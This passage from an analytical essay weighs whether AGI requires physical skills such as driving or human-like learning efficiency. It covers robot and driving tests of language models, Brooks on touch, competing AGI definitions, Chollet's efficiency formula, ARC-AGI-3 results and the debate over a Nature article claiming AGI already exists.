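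Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a pointer that it could place on an image to read off the object and its distance, its success rate at moving the arm directly rose from 6% to 32%. The models were also too slow to keep a legged robot upright, which takes about 83 commands a second. They manage one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model decided.

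The models showed the same weaknesses when they controlled a real robot dog. None of them completed a single lap of the office corridors. One treated a bin as out of the way, walked the dog into it and dragged the bin along for a couple of metres. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and made the dog charge at the door.

One of these tests supports the suspicion that Astra learned mainly about its one cone course. Berman and colleagues had models plan a whole route from a map, with no camera. On a simple L-shaped corridor, all of them improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 runs. The researchers concluded that the models were learning one sequence of moves rather than getting better at planning in general.

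### Does a robot need a sense of touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that companies will not give robots skilled hands by collecting more video and demonstrations, because these recordings show what hands look like but leave out what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. People whose fingertips have been numbed can still see a match, but they take several times as long to pick it up and light it. Brooks added that learning from large amounts of speech and images worked only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and prepare them, which they have not done for touch.

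If he is right, V-JEPA 2 and the large policies share a flaw that predicting abstract representations, as LeCun prefers, wouldn't fix. A model can't learn from video how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato if nothing in the picture changes until the tomato bursts.

The best reply is that robots can now do some physical tasks without touch. Ai and colleagues' model receives camera images and joint positions but no fingertip readings, yet it can peel vegetables, fold shirts and make espresso. Vision seems to provide more of the information these tasks need than one might expect, perhaps because a cloth or a peeler visibly moves when the grip is wrong. Touch sensors also don't help a model that hasn't learned to use them. The simulated arm in Anthropic's tests provided readings of the forces on its gripper, but the language models still failed nearly every time.

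But these successes don't involve the skills Brooks has in mind. All the robots in Ai and colleagues' experiments had simple grippers that open and close like tongs, and none had to turn a key between its fingers or find a coin in a pocket, which a child does by feel. A robot could probably clear a table without such skills, so Brooks's argument is a weaker objection to household robots than to machines meant to match human hands. A good test would be to train the same policy with and without touch data and compare the two on fragile or hidden objects.

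### Household robots on the five measures

| System | Prior experience | Task-specific practice | Conditions handled | Reliability | Breadth of other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-year-old | Evolved structure; about 51,000 waking hours | None, in LeCun's example | Most homes | No rate given | Everything else a child can do |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | More than a million hours of video | Under 62 hours of general robot data; none for the task or the laboratory | Cups and boxes on a table in two new laboratories | 65% to 80% for moving an object | Other versions recognise actions and answer questions about video |
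| π0.7 (2026) | Images and text; demonstrations from many robots; videos of people | None for shirts on the new arms; several coached sessions for the air fryer | Four new kitchens and two new bedrooms | 80% for shirts on the new arms | Many household tasks on several kinds of robot |
| GEN-1 (2026) | Over half a million hours of physical interaction, none from robots | About one hour of robot data per task | The tasks the company chose | 99% on certain tasks | A range of manual tasks |
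| Language models directing robots (2025–2026) | Vast amounts of text and images | None, or a few attempts within one session | An office; simulated kitchens | At best 40% on Butter-Bench, against 95% for people; at best 5.5% when moving an arm directly | Very wide |

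## Whether general intelligence requires physical skill or fast learning

No car can drive everywhere a person can, and no robot can do the chores in an unfamiliar kitchen the first time it is asked. To conclude from this that nobody has built AGI, LeCun has to assume that a machine with human-level general intelligence could do what an ordinary teenager can. Brooks defended this assumption in a May 2019 blog post, where he called a self-driving car "a lower bound on human level intelligence". He meant that an AGI must be able to drive, although a self-driving car need not be an AGI.

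### Is driving necessary?

Brooks based a forecast on the premise that an AGI can drive. Chris Urmson, who used to lead Google's self-driving car project, had said that driverless cars would spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks reasoned that AGI must be at least that far off. His logic is sound, since the first AGI can't arrive before the first machine that can drive. But Urmson was predicting how long the self-driving car industry would take. If a general-purpose machine came sooner and could drive, driverless cars would come with it, and Urmson's forecast would be too slow. The forecast therefore limits the date of AGI only for someone who already assumes that AGI won't arrive before the industry succeeds.

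A more obvious problem with the premise is that many intelligent people can't drive. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his University of California San Diego colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made this point in a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that AGI already exists. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They add that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to us only by radio. "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence," they conclude. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reproduces the passage in its discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

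Several readers there were unconvinced. Will Conner objected that Hawking was not disembodied, and that people who think a body matters usually mean that general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and that controlling one's movements is arguably one of those tasks. They can't consistently dismiss requiring it as a bias towards humans, because their own definition uses humans as the standard.

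Stephen Hawking lost control of his muscles, but he could still see a road and judge what to do on it. If someone had given him a car that obeyed short typed commands, he could presumably have driven it around a few cones at walking pace. The four models in DrivingBench had roughly that kind of car, since openpilot worked the pedals and the steering wheel, but three of them never reached the end of the course. In Butter-Bench, people and models used the same controls, and people completed more than twice as many tasks as the best model. Hawking's case is a reason not to count the lack of a body against a machine's general intelligence, but it is no reason to discount the failure of a model that has working cameras and controls and still drives off the course.

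Similarly, a blind person can't drive because she can't see the road, whereas Grok received a picture and mistook a gap between two cones for a gate.

Astra's slowness on the cone course may show little about its intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, leaves speed out of its list of mental faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and the network connection. It does recognize that some systems have to be quick as well as correct, and gives a self-driving car as its example.

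An AGI doesn't have to be able to physically control a car, just as Stephen Hawking didn't have to in order to be generally intelligent. But it plausibly needs the other abilities that driving requires, such as seeing that a child is about to run into the road and deciding to slow down.

### Would driving be enough?

In a 2022 interview with ZDNet, LeCun himself said it was "entirely possible that we'll have level-five autonomous cars without common sense", though somebody would have to "engineer the hell out of it". Level-five cars would drive themselves everywhere, but he expected those built this way to be as brittle as the computer vision programs that deep learning made obsolete.

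The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, makes the same point about conversation. In principle, a large enough table of stored answers could pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent. A car whose engineers had foreseen every situation and programmed a response to each would likewise not be intelligent.

LeCun's remark also makes the lack of a Level 5 car weaker evidence about general intelligence. If enough engineering could produce such a car without common sense, the lack of one may show only that the engineering is incomplete.

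Some invented numbers make it easier to see how much a driving test could prove. Suppose that an AGI with a suitable car would have a 90% chance of driving at Level 5, while a system without general intelligence would have a 30% chance, thanks to clever engineering. Success would then be

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

times as likely from an AGI as from the other system. Failure would be

0.7 / 0.1 = 7

times as likely from the system that isn't an AGI. The test tells us more when a machine fails it, which fits Brooks's idea of a lower bound. But suppose an AGI would have only a 50% chance, perhaps because its computer is too slow for traffic. Then failure would be only 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 times as likely from the system that isn't an AGI, and would prove almost nothing.

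A failure would therefore be much better evidence for LeCun's view if it came from a general-purpose model that had fast enough hardware and plenty of practice.

### How definitions of AGI treat the body

Researchers have disagreed about whether AGI must handle physical tasks for about as long as the term has existed. Mark Gubrud, who first used it in 1997, meant systems that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Factories and armies need drivers, so his AGI would presumably have to drive. Shane Legg, who came up with the term independently in 2001, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. LeCun's definition, which includes all human capabilities, is closer to Gubrud's.

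In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues (2023) propose a scale called Levels of AGI, modelled partly on the SAE driving levels. A system reaches the second level, Competent AGI, when it does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. They write that being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite" for AGI. They do require the ability to learn new tasks. They also judge a system by what it could do, whether or not it is in use, so a car that could drive everywhere would get credit for that even if the law kept it in one city.

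In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of intelligence that researchers built from a century of human ability tests. Their definition covers "core cognitive capabilities rather than physical abilities such as motor skills or tactile sensing", because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or motors.

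*A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical abilities, although the theory it uses doesn't require this. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities includes touch, the sense of one's own movement, and the control and speed of movement. McGrew co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so the omission was deliberate.

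Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten areas, such as mathematical ability and visual processing, a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that Hendrycks's definition requires parity in all ten areas, so even a full score in mathematics can't make up for a zero in another area.

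Google DeepMind's newer framework again includes physical skill. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg and two others from the Levels of AGI paper, divide intelligence into ten faculties. One is the ability to produce outputs, including text, speech and motor control, or "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". Another is learning, which includes learning by watching others and through practice. They write that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten can't match the generality of human intelligence. But they leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty, so a high score for writing might mask a low score for steering. They also propose testing people with at least a secondary education on the same tasks, and counting any tools built into the AI system as part of it.

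OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic rather than psychological terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Driving and cleaning are economically valuable, but the word "most" allows exceptions, and how many depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages. If physical work made up more than half of the total by the chosen measure, no system without a body could qualify. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the company's new statement of principles as giving AGI less weight than the charter did.

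Other proposals make physical tasks central. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad suggested a Total Turing Test, in which a machine has to match people in physical action as well as in conversation. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, a paper by robotics researchers at Brown University, likewise rejects language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence. Its title also suggests an objection to LeCun. A language model's failure to steer may not show much about its intelligence, just as an elephant's failure to write a sonnet doesn't show that it is stupid.

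*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) adapts the five driving levels to robots and reserves the top one for "genuinely all-purpose robotic agents" that can meet most of people's daily needs. The forecasting site Metaculus sets more specific criteria in its question about the first general AI system. Besides passing tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, the system must be able to assemble a scale model of a car from written instructions if given suitable robotic equipment. Allowing the equipment to be supplied deals with the Hawking problem, because the system must be able to use a body but doesn't need to have one of its own.

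### Intelligence as efficient learning

LeCun's other complaint, that machines need far too much practice, calls for a different kind of definition. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of progress towards AGI, proposed one in 2019. On his view, a list of skills can't measure intelligence, because a designer can buy skill at any one task with enough data or enough built-in knowledge. What counts is how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skills. In simplified form,

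intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the useful knowledge a system starts with, including anything its designers built in. Experience is the useful new information it picks up while learning the task. The difficulty of generalising is high when the test situations differ greatly from those in practice, and zero when the learner only has to repeat what it practised. Chollet's full version defines these quantities using a theoretical measure of information that nobody can compute exactly, so it works better as a guide to what a fair comparison needs than as a way to score learners.

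Wayve's Twizy learned from only 15 minutes of experience, but the researchers tested it on the road where it had practised. It had little generalising to do, so it gets little credit for learning quickly in the top line of the formula. The teenager gets much more because she can drive on roads she has never seen. LeCun's heavily engineered Level 5 car would score well on skill but badly on intelligence because its designers would have supplied so much of the knowledge, a point on which he and Chollet agree.

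The formula also clarifies the argument about the teenager's 17 years of preparation. Her childhood counts as priors if measurement starts at her first lesson, and as experience if it starts at birth. The denominator adds priors and experience together, so it includes her childhood in both cases, and counting only her 20 hours makes her look more efficient than she is.

How much more depends on how much of her childhood was useful for driving, which nobody knows. Hours are a poor substitute for information, but they give an idea of the range. The Virginia teenagers practised for 48 hours on average. If 1% of a teenager's 100,000 waking hours taught her something useful for driving, her total would be

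1,000 + 48 = 1,048 hours,

and if 10% did, it would be 10,048. Google's cars had driven about 52,000 hours by 2015. Compared with her practice alone, that is roughly 1,100 times as much. Compared with the larger totals, it is 50 times or 5 times as much. The built-in knowledge in Google's system widens the gap again. But the machine's hours need a discount too. The thousandth hour on the same freeway contains very little new information, so Tesla's billions of hours shrink a great deal under Chollet's definition.

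### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test that comes close to applying Chollet's idea. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple, abstract computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and reach it. The games rely only on basic knowledge that everyone has. This is meant to keep prior experience from helping much, so the test can mainly measure how much new experience the player needs.

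ARC Prize measures experience in actions, such as key presses. Before the launch, it tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level of each game is the median number of actions among people who completed that level. Leaving out everyone who gave up makes the baseline a little harder to beat.

On ARC Prize's unpublished games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model. In this set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. Astra scored 99.9% with a second set-up, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations and keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With those features and at its highest reasoning setting, it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

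Which score matters depends on what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, which supports using the 99.9% score, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. ARC Prize reports both scores but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard set-up, where Astra fell well short.

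The result weakens a simple version of LeCun's complaint. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. It found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize also describes Astra as building compact "symbolic world models" of the games, with rules for how objects interact and plans for changing them. In another set-up that let Astra write and run programs, it checked its predictions against what the game then did. This is close to what LeCun says a learner needs, and Astra did it without the kind of training he recommends.

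LeCun could answer that Astra's pretraining is an enormous prior, but so is the teenager's childhood.

The differences between the games and driving would give him a better answer. The games wait for the player to move, so Astra can think for as long as it needs, but traffic wouldn't wait. In the games, the same action always has the same effect, and there are no other drivers who might be texting or drunk. ARC Prize notes that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and says it isn't claiming that Astra meets this definition.

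### The case that AGI is already here

Chen and his colleagues would say that such tests are too strict. Their *Nature* article starts from the observation that nobody demands perfection from people. In their view, an AGI needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and more than superficial depth in each. It doesn't have to do every cognitive task, since no human can, and it doesn't have to work as a brain does or exceed human ability.

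They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson, writing for their university, sets out:

- Turing-test level takes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time.
- Expert level takes gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level work in several fields.
- Superhuman level takes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

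Chen and his colleagues argue that today's language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't require the third tier, which few humans reach. The Riemann proof would at least strengthen their case for that tier, depending on how much of the work Claude did.

They also answer LeCun's complaint about learning, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who needed a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but if they learned other games at the same rates, the fast learner could master 40 games in 40 years and the slow one only four. That makes the two players very unequal in general ability, so the example supports Chollet's view at least as well as it supports theirs.

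Unlike a slow human learner, a machine can make up for learning slowly, because engineers can train many copies at once and combine what they learn. A slow learner could eventually pick up every useful skill if no new tasks appeared. But new tasks keep appearing, and sometimes there is no time to collect more data, as when a mattress lands in the road. Learning speed therefore seems to matter most in situations the machine hasn't been prepared for.

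Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that a child learns from a few examples while a model needs vast training data, which suggests that the child recognises patterns and the model relies on volume. David Duffy replied that different amounts of data needn't mean different kinds of process. The case of a teenager learning to drive gives some support to Duffy's view, because the size of the gap depends so much on what one counts as training data, but it doesn't settle the question.

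### Replies to the claim

Most published replies attack the evidence from behaviour. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a letter to *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that test scores are poor evidence of flexibility, because companies train their models for the tests and the models then do worse in situations that differ only slightly. They also say the article lowers the standard for AGI. They write that the term originally meant competence across a wide range of environments, and that current systems still lack lasting goals and rely on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes.

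Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint about the definition is partly right. Gubrud's definition would exclude today's models, but Legg's early definition, which didn't require physical skill, has as good a claim to be the original. Their complaint about tests is somewhat weaker now, since it is hard to train for games that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. It is still strong for driving, where good results on recorded scenes don't guarantee good results on the road. A Level 5 test would require the reliability in new places that they find missing.

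In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs at all. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, but that we can explain what language models do by statistical next-token prediction. To establish AGI, researchers would have to show behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

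If Vannacci is right, no driving test could show that a language model has general intelligence. A model that drove perfectly through Delhi in the monsoon would still be predicting tokens, and he could explain its driving the same way he explains its essays. But we can know how engineers trained a model without knowing how it solves a problem. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Similarly, knowing that evolution produced animals doesn't explain away their intelligence.

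In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* article's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. The driving argument relies on much the same assumption, since LeCun judges machines by what they can do. Someone who rejects that assumption would therefore consider both sides' evidence irrelevant.

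*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI. This is a smaller objection, but it may matter more here. Hawking and the alien on the radio are clearly intelligent, but whether a machine like them would count as an AGI depends on what the term is meant to include.

### Which definitions support the driving argument

The table lists LeCun's two complaints separately because several definitions accept only one of them. It assumes a general-purpose system that has had a fair chance to drive, which no model has had yet.

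| Definition | It can't drive wherever people can | It needs far more practice than people |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's: all human capabilities | Rules out AGI | Rules out AGI, since learning quickly is a human capability |
| Harnad's Total Turing Test | Rules out AGI | Counts only if it shows in what the machine does |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, acquired as efficiently | Rules out AGI if practice can't fix it | Rules out AGI |
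| *Toward Embodied AGI*: all-purpose robots | Counts against the top level if driving is among people's daily needs | Misses the point |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties | Undecided, since motor control is only part of one faculty | Counts, since learning is a faculty |
| Morris and colleagues: Levels of AGI | Fails, since physical tasks are optional | Counts if it amounts to being unable to learn new tasks |
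| OpenAI's charter: most valuable work | Fails by itself, since "most" allows exceptions | Misses the point |
| Metaculus: four tests | Misses the point, since the robotic task is assembling a model car | Misses the point |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's mind | Fails, since motor skills don't count | Mostly misses the point, since the tests ask whether learning lasts |
| Chen and his colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks | Fails | Fails |

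The argument is strongest under LeCun's definition and ARC Prize's, which both require everything a person can do or learn. It is weakest under definitions that require only most of what a mind can do. Even under those, a system can fall short by failing at the parts of driving that don't involve the body. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, exclude steering but test whether a model can find its way through a space, follow a long video and react quickly.

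Their definition also rules out GPT-5 without a driving test, because the model scored zero for storing new memories. Newer models may do better on the memory test, but what Astra learned on the cone course also lasted only as long as the conversation.
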